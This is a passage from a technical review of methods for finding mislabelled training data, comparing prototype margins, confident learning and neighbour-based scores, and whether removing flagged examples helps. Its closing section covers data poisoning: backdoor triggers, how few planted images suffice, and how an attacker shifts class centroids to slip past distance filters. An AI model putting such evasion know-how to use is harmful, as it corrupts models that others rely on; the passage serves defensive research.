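$$\max_{c\neq y}\log \bar p_c - \log \bar p_y$$

A high score suggests that an example is mislabelled. The method was the outright best in only 4 of the 17 settings, but close to the best in nearly all the image settings. It was less dependable on tabular data. On a set of fetal heart recordings, it left 30.6% of the errors in place, compared with 20.9% for a method that clusters the logit margins recorded during training.

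Using the margin instead of the loss matters most when mislabelled examples from a given class all get the same wrong label. On CIFAR-100 with this kind of noise, called paired noise, switching from the final loss to the final logit margin cut the remaining errors from 49.3% to 29.6%, before any averaging. With symmetric noise, the switch made little difference.

Confident learning's poor results are more surprising. The method normally sets the number of examples to flag, so fixing the number of checks might put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the image comparisons with the number of flags produced by each of its three main versions. The margin of averaged probabilities left fewer errors every time. The researchers suggest that the separate models are weaker because each trains on less data, and that one model's confidence may not be comparable with another's.

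Confident learning also performed poorly on real label errors in an audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of document pages. Reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of its 40,000 test pages. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that confident learning with default settings found fewer than a quarter of these pages. When it was used to rank the pages, only 34.5–40.0% of the top 11.8% had wrong or doubtful labels. On Pickler and colleagues' measure, at least 60% of the errors would remain, which is worse than any image result in the table. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* reports similarly low recall on medical images.

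For some classes, nearly every score fails to find the wrong labels. One Clothing1M class in the benchmark has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better on it than random checking. A prototype would probably fail too, because most of the images averaged to make it don't belong to the class.

The benchmark includes no prototype score, and it excludes detectors that use external pretrained models or neighbours in an embedding space. Its results are good evidence for averaging a logit margin over training, but they can't show whether a prototype margin would do better.

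### Prototypes and rivals on the same images

Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They argue for a gradient score, so they had little reason to favour one older score over another. In their fully trained image networks, the prototype margin had a higher AUROC than the training loss in all 22 settings and than the ten-neighbour vote in 21. The vote has only 11 possible values, so many examples tie, which probably explains part of the gap.

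They also tested asymmetric noise, moving labels to one similar class. The prototype margin used last-layer embeddings from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the noisy labels. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype margin | 0.956 | 0.796 |
| Confident learning | 0.919 | 0.691 |
| TracIn, from gradients at several checkpoints | 0.909 | 0.709 |
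| Label-swap score, from gradients | 0.992 | 0.935 |

On human, web and symmetric noise, confident learning did better than the prototype margin in all 11 settings with this network, averaging 0.969 against 0.900. The comparison is unfair to prototypes, because the margin came from a network that had memorised its wrong labels, while confident learning used models trained for only 10 epochs and without the example being scored.

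The early checkpoints give a fairer comparison. After two epochs, the plain training loss had a higher AUROC than confident learning in all six settings for which Li and colleagues report both. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, for example, the AUROC was 0.980 for the early loss and 0.967 for confident learning. The prototype margin generally beat the loss at that stage, so it is probably at least as good as confident learning on these images, and it doesn't need the four extra training runs.

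### Similarity to every other example

Kim, Yun and Song (2023), in *Neural Relation Graph*, a different team from the one behind FINE, compare each example with the whole dataset. Their starting score adds up an example's similarity to everything with a different label and subtracts its similarity to everything with the same label:

$$s_i = \sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i} k(i,j) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i:\,y_j=y_i} k(i,j)$$

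If the similarity $k$ were simply the cosine, the sums would collapse into class totals:

$$s_i = \hat z_i\cdot\Big(\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\hat z_j - \sum_{j\neq i:\,y_j=y_i}\hat z_j\Big)$$

where $\hat z$ is an embedding rescaled to length one. The score would then be a prototype comparison in disguise, weighted by class size. Neural Relation Graph differs because it sets negative cosines to zero, multiplies by the probability that the network puts the two examples in the same class, and raises the result to the fourth power. If the predictions match equally well, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.9 counts about ten times as much as one with a cosine of 0.5, so nearby examples dominate. The method then marks the highest-scoring examples as suspect, reverses the sign of their contributions and recomputes the scores until they settle.

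The main test used ImageNet with 8% wrong labels. Kim and colleagues replaced correct labels with the class another network ranked second, which gives more plausible mistakes than random labels do. The embeddings came from the last layer of MAE-Large, a vision transformer pretrained without labels and then trained on the noisy labels. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

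| Score | AUROC | Average precision | Good labels flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to all examples | 0.914 | 0.526 | 30.5% |
| Margin between predicted probabilities | 0.875 | 0.484 | 60.8% |
| TracIn | 0.888 | 0.415 | 47.9% |
| Training loss | 0.864 | 0.424 | 72.4% |

The similarity score helps most in finding the last few errors. To catch 95% of all wrong labels, a person would have to check about 36% of the images using the similarity score and 64% using the probability margin. But embeddings alone did not beat the classifier's output on every measure. Without the term for matching predictions, the similarity score's average precision fell to 0.471, slightly below the probability margin's. Reversing the contributions of suspect examples helped only a little, cutting the share of good labels flagged from 37.2% to 35.3% in one test.

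The similarity score's advantage over the probability margin also shrank when both scores were averaged over four training checkpoints. Average precision rose to 0.562 for similarity and 0.544 for the margin. The averaged margin beat the similarity score from a single finished network, which supports the benchmark's argument for keeping a training history.

Results on other data were closer. On the ImageNet validation set, where human reviewers had corrected about 29% of the labels, similarity had an average precision of 0.733 with MAE-Large, and the best other method had 0.708. Two text datasets were tested with RoBERTa embeddings and 10% of the labels changed. Similarity scored higher on film reviews (0.881 against 0.861), but the loss scored higher on MNLI (0.764 against 0.758), where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

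Comparing individual examples was especially useful for finding out-of-set images. Kim and colleagues added 10,000 outside images with random labels to a 100-class version of ImageNet, about 8% of the total, and trained a vision transformer on all the images. When the outside images were landscapes and indoor scenes, distance to nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.990 and the similarity score 0.993, compared with only 0.708 for the network's highest predicted probability. The outside images were evidently still distinguishable after the network had trained on them with random labels.

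They left Mahalanobis distance out of that test because, they said, it needs clean training data, and they did not test any prototype score for wrong labels. On unfamiliar test images, Mahalanobis distance did worse than both alternatives. With MAE-Large, its AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.901 for nearest neighbours and 0.911 for similarity. The gap was much larger with a ResNet-50, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.693, nearest neighbours 0.822 and similarity 0.870.

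### Borrowing labels from a separate set

The September 2025 study *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* asks the most similar examples in a separate set of 1,000 to vote on each label. Its tests use Snippets, a set of web search results in eight classes, and IMDB, film reviews in two classes. A BERT model fine-tuned on the noisy labels supplies the last-layer embeddings. These are the detection accuracies with cosine similarity:

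| Noise | Snippets, 5% wrong | Snippets, 20% wrong | IMDB, 5% wrong | IMDB, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.3% | 93.1% | 65.0% | 78.8% |
| Each class to one other | 86.7% | 92.9% | 67.8% | 78.8% |
| Concentrated in dense groups | 47.6% | 79.5% | 55.6% | 60.0% |

Scores based on predicted probabilities also did well on the first two kinds of noise but did poorly on dense groups of errors. Taking the voters from a separate set should help with these groups, because mislabelled examples then can't vote for one another's labels. However, the study takes its voters from the validation data and appears to corrupt only the training labels. If so, its method has 1,000 clean labels that the probability scores don't use.

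Cosine similarity beat the dot product, which also depends on vector length, in every BERT comparison. The paper attributes this to mislabelled texts having shorter embeddings than correctly labelled ones. The paper includes no prototype baseline, although the same 1,000 examples would have been enough to compute one mean per class.

### Neighbours and centroids together

*An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) combines a neighbour vote with a centroid distance. The number of neighbours is the square root of the class size. An optional third score measures the gap between the network's predictions and the label, averaged over training. The method fits two overlapping bell curves to these scores and removes the examples in the more suspicious group.

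The centroid distance is an example's cosine distance to the nearest cluster centre, whatever the example's label. The k-means algorithm finds these centres without using the labels. If the centres match the cat and dog prototypes, image B, the mislabelled dog, scores only 0.014 because it is close to the dogs, while the ordinary cat A scores 0.006. B's cosine distance to the prototype of its label is 0.836, so ignoring the label loses most of the evidence that B is mislabelled. In plots for handwritten digits, mislabelled images still tended to lie further from the centres, perhaps because training had pulled them part of the way towards their wrong class.

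Fang and colleagues did not test the neighbour vote and centroid distance separately, so the centroid's contribution is unknown. They did compare results with and without the training-error score. Adding it lowered precision in 16 of 24 settings and raised it in 7. The largest gain was on a 100-class ImageNet subset with 20% wrong labels and ResNet-50 embeddings, where precision rose from 63% to 92%. On handwritten digits, also with 20% wrong labels but with vision-transformer embeddings, precision fell from 98% to 67%.

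All the noise was symmetric. These are precision and recall for the version without training error, using last-layer ResNet-50 embeddings, alongside confident learning:

| Dataset and noise | Neighbours and centroids | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 46% / 97% | 53% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 96% / 95% | 72% / 90% |
| ImageNet subset, 5% | 20% / 99% | 25% / 83% |
| ImageNet subset, 40% | 96% / 98% | 73% / 85% |

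The combined method looks much better than confident learning at 40% noise, but confident learning ran on a smaller network to save time, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the network. At 5% noise, the combined method flagged about a quarter of the ImageNet subset, and four in five of the flagged labels were actually correct.

### Computing cost and small classes

A prototype score compares each example with one prototype per class, while a full similarity score compares it with every example. For 1.2 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes, that is 1,000 comparisons per image instead of 1.2 million. Total running time falls by much less. With MAE-Large on one graphics card, Kim and colleagues needed 6,900 seconds to compute the embeddings and 420 to compute the similarities, so eliminating the similarity step would save only 6% of the total for those two steps. Computing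 gradients took 21,000 seconds. Comparison time matters more when a method repeats the comparisons at every training step, as PRISM does.

Prototype margins have a clearer speed advantage over confident learning. Li and colleagues took about 23 minutes to train confident learning's four extra models on CIFAR images, whereas a prototype margin needs only one pass through an existing network.

Prototypes also work better than neighbour votes in very small classes. If a class has five examples, each has at most four neighbours with the same label, so a majority vote among ten neighbours flags all five. A mean of five embeddings is rough but can still rank the examples, and RoLT's class-by-class distances stayed useful in classes with fewer than 20 images. Weighted similarity to all examples also works well on small samples. Its average precision fell only from 0.526 to 0.502 with 12,000 ImageNet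 images, about 12 per class.

Someone who controls the training run can calculate the averaged logit margin with almost no extra computation, and it has the broadest evidence for finding wrong labels. None of these studies compares it with a prototype margin averaged over the same epochs. Prototypes are most attractive when only embeddings and labels are available, while neighbour distances seem better for finding images that belong to no class.

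## Does removing or down-weighting flagged examples give a better model?

Removing or down-weighting flagged examples usually improves a model when many labels are wrong and most of the flags are right. When few labels are wrong or the flags are doubtful, the gain is small, and removing too many examples can make the model worse.

### What removal gains and what it costs

Removing flagged examples discards correctly labelled ones along with mislabelled ones. The earlier cut-off flags 90% of the mislabelled examples and 5% of the correctly labelled ones. If 40% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, removing everything flagged reduces the share of mislabelled examples to 6.6% and leaves 61% of the data. If 3% are wrong, the share falls to 0.3%, but most of the discarded examples are correctly labelled.

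Rare labelling errors in the training data may do little harm. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) found that a few mislabelled training examples had limited effect on handwriting recognition because correct examples far outnumbered them. A modest number of errors in the evaluation data had a larger effect, distorting the measured accuracy.

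Li and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence on removal. They flagged training examples with their gradient test, removed them and retrained the network. As a control, they removed the same number of random examples. These are some of the test accuracies for the vision transformer:

| Training labels | No removal | Flagged removed | Random removed | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 48.1% | 94.7% | 49.9% | 98.4% |
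| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, best human labels | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% | 90.8% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% | – |

Removing flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gains depended on which examples were removed. On clean data, the test flagged at most 1.2% of examples, and removing them changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

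The table also shows that removing flagged examples can recover less than half of the lost accuracy even when detection is good. On CIFAR-100N, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.912, but removal recovered only about 31% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Of the flagged examples, 95.5% were mislabelled, but they included only about half of the errors, so roughly a quarter of the remaining labels were wrong. By contrast, removal recovered 93% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise.

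More precise flags don't always give a better model either. Across 11 settings, 93.7% of the examples removed by the gradient test had wrong labels, compared with 84.6% for confident learning, which removed up to 2.8 times as many. The retrained networks were almost equally accurate, at 90.2% with the gradient test and 90.3% with confident learning, evidently because these datasets had enough good examples to lose some without harm. When the examples with the highest loss were removed instead, 75.3% of them had wrong labels and the retrained networks were 85.8% accurate.

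These gains are limited evidence for prototype scores, for two reasons. The original networks had trained well past their best test accuracy, so stopping earlier would probably have recovered part of the gain without any cleaning. The flags also came from gradients, and a prototype margin would have needed an early checkpoint to find most of the same errors. ALED, which uses class means, cut test error by a third, but that result comes from random label errors in a small medical dataset.

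Removing examples flagged by a poor detector can give a worse model than removing none. *SELECT* (2025) presents a detector for wrong transcriptions in photographs of text and compares it with other detectors and with random removal, removing the same number of images each time. Removing the images *SELECT* flagged raised recognition accuracy, while most of the alternatives lowered it.

### When cleaning brings no gain

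*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) reports a clear negative result on 870,514 real records. The task is to predict which apps Google will take down for breaking its rules. The labels show only whether an app disappeared, so a game withdrawn by its developer is labelled as removed, and a spam app that nobody has caught yet is labelled as stable.

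They used three detectors. One looks for apps that are unusual for their label, which is the closest of the three to a prototype distance. Another uses a vote of the nearest neighbours, and the third flags apps whose label disagrees with a classifier that did not train on them. They removed the flagged apps from the training data only:

| Apps removed | Number | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.791 |
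| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.790 |
| Unusual for their label | 30,430 | 0.788 |
| Outvoted by their neighbours | 162,690 | 0.785 |
| Contradicted by the classifier | 185,451 | 0.768 |

Removing flagged apps never improved the model, and performance dropped further as more were removed. Having less data doesn't explain the drop, because a similar model trained on only 100,000 apps had an AUROC of 0.794. Swapping the labels of the apps flagged by all three detectors didn't help either.

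Some of the flagged labels were probably wrong. Among removed apps that two malware scanners also judged harmful, flagged apps appeared at as little as 0.43 times the expected rate. A model trained only on apps flagged by all three detectors learned the usual pattern in reverse (AUROC 0.25), but this would happen even if every label were correct, because two of the detectors select apps whose labels contradict that pattern. A model trained only on the unusual apps had an AUROC of 0.60, which suggests that many of their labels were right.

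Cleaning may also help without raising the test score, because the test labels have the same flaws as the training labels. A model that learns to predict voluntary withdrawals is scored as correct when it does so. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* shows this effect in scanned documents. Reviewers corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages. LayoutLMv3, a document-reading network trained on the original labels, predicted the old label for 75.8% of those pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. The two models that scored highest on the original test labels were the two whose accuracy fell when the labels were corrected. Anyone comparing models before and after cleaning therefore needs at least a small test set with carefully checked labels.

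### Remove, relabel, down-weight or keep without a label

Most training minimises a sum of losses, which can include a weight for each example:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i)$$

Removal sets the example's weight $w_i$ to zero, down-weighting reduces it, and relabelling changes the label $y_i$. A fourth option keeps the image $x_i$ but ignores its label. The network then learns from its own predictions, or learns to give the same answer for two altered copies of the image.

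Relabelling has the most to gain and also the most to lose. Let $\pi$ be the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and $q$ the chance that the proposed label is right when the old one is wrong. Leaving the labels alone keeps a share $1-\pi$ of them correct, while replacing them all makes a share $\pi q$ correct. Relabelling therefore reduces the number of errors only if

$$\pi > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

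More than 58% of the flags must be right when $q = 0.73$, the median for Li and colleagues' gradient test. The threshold rises to 93% when $q = 0.08$, the best result for the nearest other prototype in their fully trained networks.

*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* reports that correcting labels raised macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, by about 10% compared with training on the corrupted data. But in one labelling condition, other correction methods gave better models. The paper concludes that the benefit depends on which examples a method corrects as well as how many it gets right. Pickler and colleagues also warn that relabelling can introduce new errors.

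Down-weighting is a compromise between keeping and removing examples when the flags are uncertain. If 60 of 100 flagged examples are mislabelled, a weight of 0.2 makes them count as 12 mislabelled examples and 8 correctly labelled ones. But a small positive weight doesn't change which predictions minimise an example's loss, so a network that trains for long enough can still memorise the wrong label.

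Keeping the image without its label avoids both problems if the image belongs to one of the classes. For instance, reusing the images that PRISM rejects improved retrieval. Keeping the image makes less sense if it belongs to none of the classes, as with a zoo map, because every possible prediction is wrong.

*Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats different kinds of bad example differently. Its network learns a prototype and a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. It trains normally on images whose labels agree with their neighbours, discards images that probably belong to none of the classes, and uses the remaining suspects with reduced weight and softened labels.

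On three sets of web photographs with naturally occurring noise, these were the test accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival on average | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 60.8% | 86.6% | 89.9% |
| Birds | 64.4% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Cars | 60.6% | 88.9% | 89.5% |

The large gains over ordinary training come from the method as a whole. Pan and colleagues also tested training the prototypes on the suspects with wrong labels as well as the accepted images, using a version of CIFAR-100 with out-of-set images. Adding the suspects raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.0% with 40% asymmetric noise and made no difference with 80% symmetric noise. Performance was best when the method discarded about 10% of the images as out-of-set, and it fell as that share grew because the method was then discarding useful examples.

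### Cleaning the WorldCereal crop data

Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues reported the fullest test of a prototype score on real training data in *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (July 2026). They cleaned the data behind WorldCereal, a system funded by the European Space Agency that maps crops worldwide. Its several million labelled locations come from farm registers, field surveys and older maps, each with its own errors.

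An encoder pretrained without these labels turns a year of monthly satellite and weather data for each location into a 128-dimensional embedding. A single worldwide prototype per crop would be a poor reference, because wheat in one climate looks different from wheat in another. The method therefore compares each sample only with others of the same crop in the same area:

1. Group the samples that have the same label and lie in the same cell of a map grid. Merge groups that are too small, for example under 50 samples, with neighbouring ones, and leave out any that remain too small.
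2. Compute the group's mean embedding, drop the most distant samples, and recompute the mean until it settles. This trimmed centroid reduces masking.
3. Measure each sample's cosine distance to the trimmed centroid and its average cosine distance to its nearest neighbours in the group.
4. Rescale both distances to run from 0 to 1 within the group and average them. Combine the result with the sample's rank and a robust measure of how far it lies from the group's median.
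5. Flag samples that score more than four median absolute deviations above the group's median, up to 10% of the group. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a score from the median. Flagged samples in about the top 2% of the group are "suspects", and those in about the top 1% are "candidates".

Flagged samples can also get a reduced weight. With a combined score $m$, a threshold $t$ and a small minimum weight $c_{\min}$, the weight is

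$$w = c_{\min} + (1-c_{\min})\exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{y}{1-y}\right), \qquad y = \max\left(0, \frac{m-t}{1-t}\right)$$

The stricter of two versions uses $t = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.23$. Ignoring the minimum, a flagged sample scoring 0.975 has a weight of 0.79, and one scoring 0.99 has 0.40. Unflagged samples keep a weight of 1.

#### Finding planted errors

To measure detection, Shah and colleagues changed some labels to a random crop or, for a harder test, to a crop grown in the same area. They then trained WorldCereal's own model on the real data with eleven treatments, including removal at different levels and several kinds of weighting. The last two columns show macro-F1 for crops without cleaning, and the gain from the best treatment with the stricter version:

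| Region | AUROC, random errors | AUROC, local crop swaps | Macro-F1 | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Africa | 0.66 | 0.67 | 34.2 | +2.0 |
| Middle Africa | 0.83 | 0.75 | 78.6 | +3.4 |
| South-Eastern Asia | 0.84 | 0.66 | 90.5 | +2.2 |
| South America | 0.83 | 0.76 | 58.4 | +1.2 |
| Southern Asia | 0.79 | 0.75 | 71.4 | +1.5 |

When every label from one source was wrong, the AUROC was 0.50. The mislabelled samples can dominate their local group and shift its centroid, so they don't look unusual.

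Comparing samples locally clearly helped. When all of a region's samples of a crop were put in one group, the average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66 for random errors and from 0.72 to 0.62 for local swaps. Two standard outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor, scored 0.50, but they are not a useful comparison because they ignored the labels, so changing a label at random could not change a sample's score.

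An encoder fine-tuned for WorldCereal raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 for random errors and from 0.72 to 0.75 for local swaps. The gain may be smaller for real errors, because the encoder could have memorised them if it was trained on the original labels. It was not trained on the planted errors.

#### Did the crop model improve?

The best treatment improved both crop macro-F1 and land-cover classification in all five regions, the first by 2.1 points on average and the second by 0.3 to 1.7 points. With the less strict version, the average crop gain was 1.4 points, and in South America even the best treatment was 1.0 point worse than no cleaning.

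Shah and colleagues point out that they trained each model with only one random seed, that repeated baseline runs varied by about 0.8 points, and that reporting the best of eleven treatments overstates the gains. As a rough estimate, if 0.8 is the standard deviation between runs and the treatments do nothing, the best of eleven independent runs would beat the baseline by about 1.3 points on average. The gains in South America and Southern Asia are close to that, while the gain in Middle Africa is well above it. The average gain of 2.1 points is therefore probably due partly to real improvement and partly to choosing the best of eleven results.

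A test that used less compute, run with three seeds, supports a smaller effect. Shah and colleagues trained CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, on the frozen embeddings. Removing samples with a weight below 0.90 raised macro-F1 by 0.7 points on average, while removing all flagged samples lowered it by 1.1 points.

Removing everything flagged was also the worst policy on average for the full WorldCereal model, which may be because it discards too many good samples. In the detection results for four of the five regions, randomly changed labels were 4.3 to 5.0 times as common among flagged samples as in the data overall. If 5% of all labels are wrong, about 22–25% of flagged samples are mislabelled, so removing them all discards three or four good samples for every bad one. The best policies removed only the candidates or reduced the weights of flagged samples, although noisier regions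 benefited from stronger filtering.

The gains came mostly from rare and easily confused crops. In Southern Asia, the F1 score for millet rose by 15 points, while scores for common crops hardly changed. This is encouraging, given the risk that distance scores pose to small groups, but F1 scores for rare crops also vary most between runs.

Other evidence on the real flags is mixed. Giving flagged test samples less weight raised the measured crop macro-F1 of 54 of 55 trained models, by 0.59 points on average. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this would also happen if the flagged samples were correctly labelled but difficult. An annotator who checked flagged samples against satellite photographs judged none of the crop flags clearly wrong, but could not decide on many of them. Of the maize flags, 66% looked like real anomalies and 34% were uncertain. Shah and colleagues report no control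 that removes an equal number of random samples.

### Building the distance into training

Some methods recompute prototype distances during training, so that the embeddings and the selection of examples can improve each other. *Class Prototype-based Cleaner for Label Noise Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds prototypes to DivideMix, which treats examples with a high training loss as unlabelled and uses the same loss distribution for all classes.

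Their version still uses the loss, but only to teach the prototypes. It moves low-loss examples towards the prototype of their label and high-loss examples away from it. It then keeps an example's label if the example is similar enough to that prototype, and otherwise treats the example as unlabelled. The researchers tested this by changing only the selection method. These are the test accuracies:

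| Selection method | CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | WebVision, web labels | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | Clothing1M, web labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, all classes together | 41.2% | 76.3% | 94.6% | 74.7% |
| Loss, each class separately | 45.6% | 78.7% | 94.2% | 74.2% |
| Prototypes taught by loss, all classes together | 48.9% | 79.4% | 94.7% | 75.4% |
| Prototypes taught by loss, each class separately | 54.6% | 79.6% | 94.3% | 74.4% |

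Selecting examples with prototypes beat the corresponding loss-based selection every time. The gain was large at 90% noise but only 0.2 to 0.7 points on Clothing1M. On WebVision, a set of photographs from the web, much of the improvement came from treating each class separately, which is also possible with loss-based selection. Treating classes separately lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. Huang and colleagues explain that some classes in the asymmetric data have no errors, so looking for two groups in each class rejects good but difficult examples.

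Wani, Bucarelli and Silvestri (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels through Learnable Weighting and Centroid Similarity*, combine a centroid distance with a second safeguard. Their loss for example $i$ is

$$-s_i \log(p_i + u_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the given label, and $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the example and its class centroid, with negative values set to zero. The paper calls $s_i$ a soft label, but this formula uses it as a weight. The discount $u_i$ starts near zero, grows whenever the network predicts a different class from the label, and shrinks when the two agree.

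The discount multiplies the push towards the given label by $p_i/(p_i+u_i)$. With their settings for CIFAR-100, $u_i$ reaches about 0.04 after 20 epochs of disagreement. If the network gives the label a probability $p_i$ of 1%, the push is a fifth of its usual strength. A well-learned example with $u_i$ near zero keeps almost all of its push.

Without the discount, the distance weight gave promising results early in training, but accuracy on new images later fell, as one would expect once the network memorises wrong labels. Wani and colleagues also tried the discount alone. They report that adding the distance weight further reduces the influence of noisy examples, but give no accuracy figures for the difference.

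With both parts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 51.4% to 74.9% with 20% symmetric noise and from 20.2% to 40.5% with 80%. SOP, another method that learns an adjustment for each example but uses no centroids, reached 68.4% and 32.8% when Wani and colleagues ran it. SOP's published result at 20% noise is higher, at 74.7% with 45,000 training images. The centroid method reached 73.4% with the same number of images. On a 50-class version of WebVision, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.3% with SOP and 83.3% with the centroid method.

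A small set of trusted labels can prevent bad examples from shifting the prototypes. In *Bounded-Distance Prototype Reweighting for Noisy-Label Robustness in Image Classification*, Khudhair (2026) treats 15% of the training images in a skin-lesion dataset as trusted and computes each class prototype from those alone. The distance from an image to a prototype is a sum over coordinates, and each coordinate contributes less than 1, so a few extreme coordinates can't dominate. An image gets less weight if it is farther from the prototype of its labelled class than 99% of the trusted images in that class. The best version keeps the prototypes fixed throughout training.

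With 30% of the untrusted labels changed at random, validation accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.4%, and with 50% it rose from 74.0% to 78.9%. With clean labels it fell slightly, from 83.4% to 82.9%. These are averages over three seeds, each taken from the epoch with the best validation AUROC.

Khudhair compares the method only with ordinary training on the noisy labels and does not test it without the distance weights. The method also adds two other terms to the loss and uses information about which labels to trust, so the distance weights may not account for all of the gain. A baseline that gives the trusted images extra weight without using distances could help separate these explanations.

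## Do the scores catch deliberately poisoned data?

Distance scores catch many poisoned examples if those examples form a separate group in the embedding. They fail when poisoned and clean examples overlap, and an attacker can try to cause this overlap.

### How poisoned data differ from mistakes

An attacker who plants examples can choose them to get past a filter. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes that the attacker knows the filter, the training method and all the clean data, because relying on secrecy is poor security practice.

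Attackers also have different goals. Some want to lower the model's overall accuracy. Others want it to misclassify particular inputs, such as one photograph of a frog, and otherwise work normally. Still others plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a trigger appears, such as a small mark on an image. Ordinary test accuracy reveals only the first kind of damage. Checking the labels may not help either, because some poisoned images have the label that any person would give them.

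A filter also has to be more thorough with poisoned data than with accidental errors. Removing half of the accidental errors usually improves the model, but a backdoor can work with very few examples. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, planted 125 images in CIFAR-10, or 0.25% of the training data, and the backdoor worked on 63% of test images with the trigger. With 500 planted images, it worked on 94%. A filter that catches three quarters of 500 planted images still leaves 125, which can be enough for a working backdoor.

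### Centroid filters with a guarantee

Steinhardt and colleagues studied attacks that lower overall accuracy in two-class problems. They combined two filters. The "sphere" removes examples whose own-class distance exceeds a cut-off. The "slab" removes examples that are too far from their own class mean along the line between the two class means. Like the squared prototype margin, it depends only on position along that line.

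Instead of testing a list of attacks, they calculate a limit on the damage from any attack that passes the filters. Suppose there are $n$ clean examples and the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ more, all inside the region $F$ that the filters allow. If $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is the loss of a model $\theta$ on an example, then

$$\text{average clean loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

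The left side refers to the model that the defender ends up with, and the right side can use any model $\theta$ at all. The argument has three steps:

1. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so that total is no higher than it would be for $\theta$.
2. For a fixed $\theta$, the attacker can do no worse than put every poisoned example at the allowed point where the loss is highest. This gives the second term.
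3. Losses can't be negative, so the loss on the clean data alone is no higher than the total.

An algorithm then searches for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit. For example, if some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in $F$, an attacker who adds 30% more examples can't push the average clean loss above 0.09. The limit is useful when the filters remove any example that a good model would get badly wrong.

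The guarantee holds only if training finds the model with the lowest loss, which is realistic for a linear classifier on fixed embeddings but not for a whole deep network. Loss on new data must also be close to loss on the clean training data, and the filters must not remove clean examples that the model needs. That last condition may not hold, because the cut-offs were set to discard about 30% of the clean data. The calculation also requires the clean data, so it can be used to compare filters in advance but not to certify a dataset that someone may already have poisoned.

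Steinhardt and colleagues tested linear classifiers on handwritten 1s and 7s, on embeddings of dog and fish photographs, and on film reviews represented by the words they contain. The poisoned examples are a percentage of the clean ones:

| Data | Poisoned examples added | Test error before | Test error, true centroids | Test error, centroids from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
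| Dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| Film reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |

With the true centroids, the guarantee limits the error to 7% on the digits and 10% on the dogs and fish. The film reviews were much easier to attack. Their vocabulary has 89,527 words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so many harmful examples can pass the filters.

The last column is more realistic, because a defender rarely knows the true centroids. Here the attacker deliberately causes masking by shifting the means so that more harmful examples fall within the cut-offs. Both image datasets were still safe, according to the calculation, when the attacker added no more than 5% poisoned data.

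Computing the centroids from a small trusted set prevents this shift. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies such a filter, which the attacker knows but can't alter, and proves that under some conditions no attacker can steer training to a chosen harmful model. However, *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) criticises outlier filters for needing purely clean data and for usually targeting only one type of attack.

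### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a distance. Their method assumes an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the share of poisoned examples in a class:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and take each example's embedding from one of the later layers.
2. For each label, subtract the class mean $\mu$ and find the direction $v$ along which the embeddings vary most.
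3. Score each example by $\tau_i = \big((z_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class, one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train a new network from scratch.

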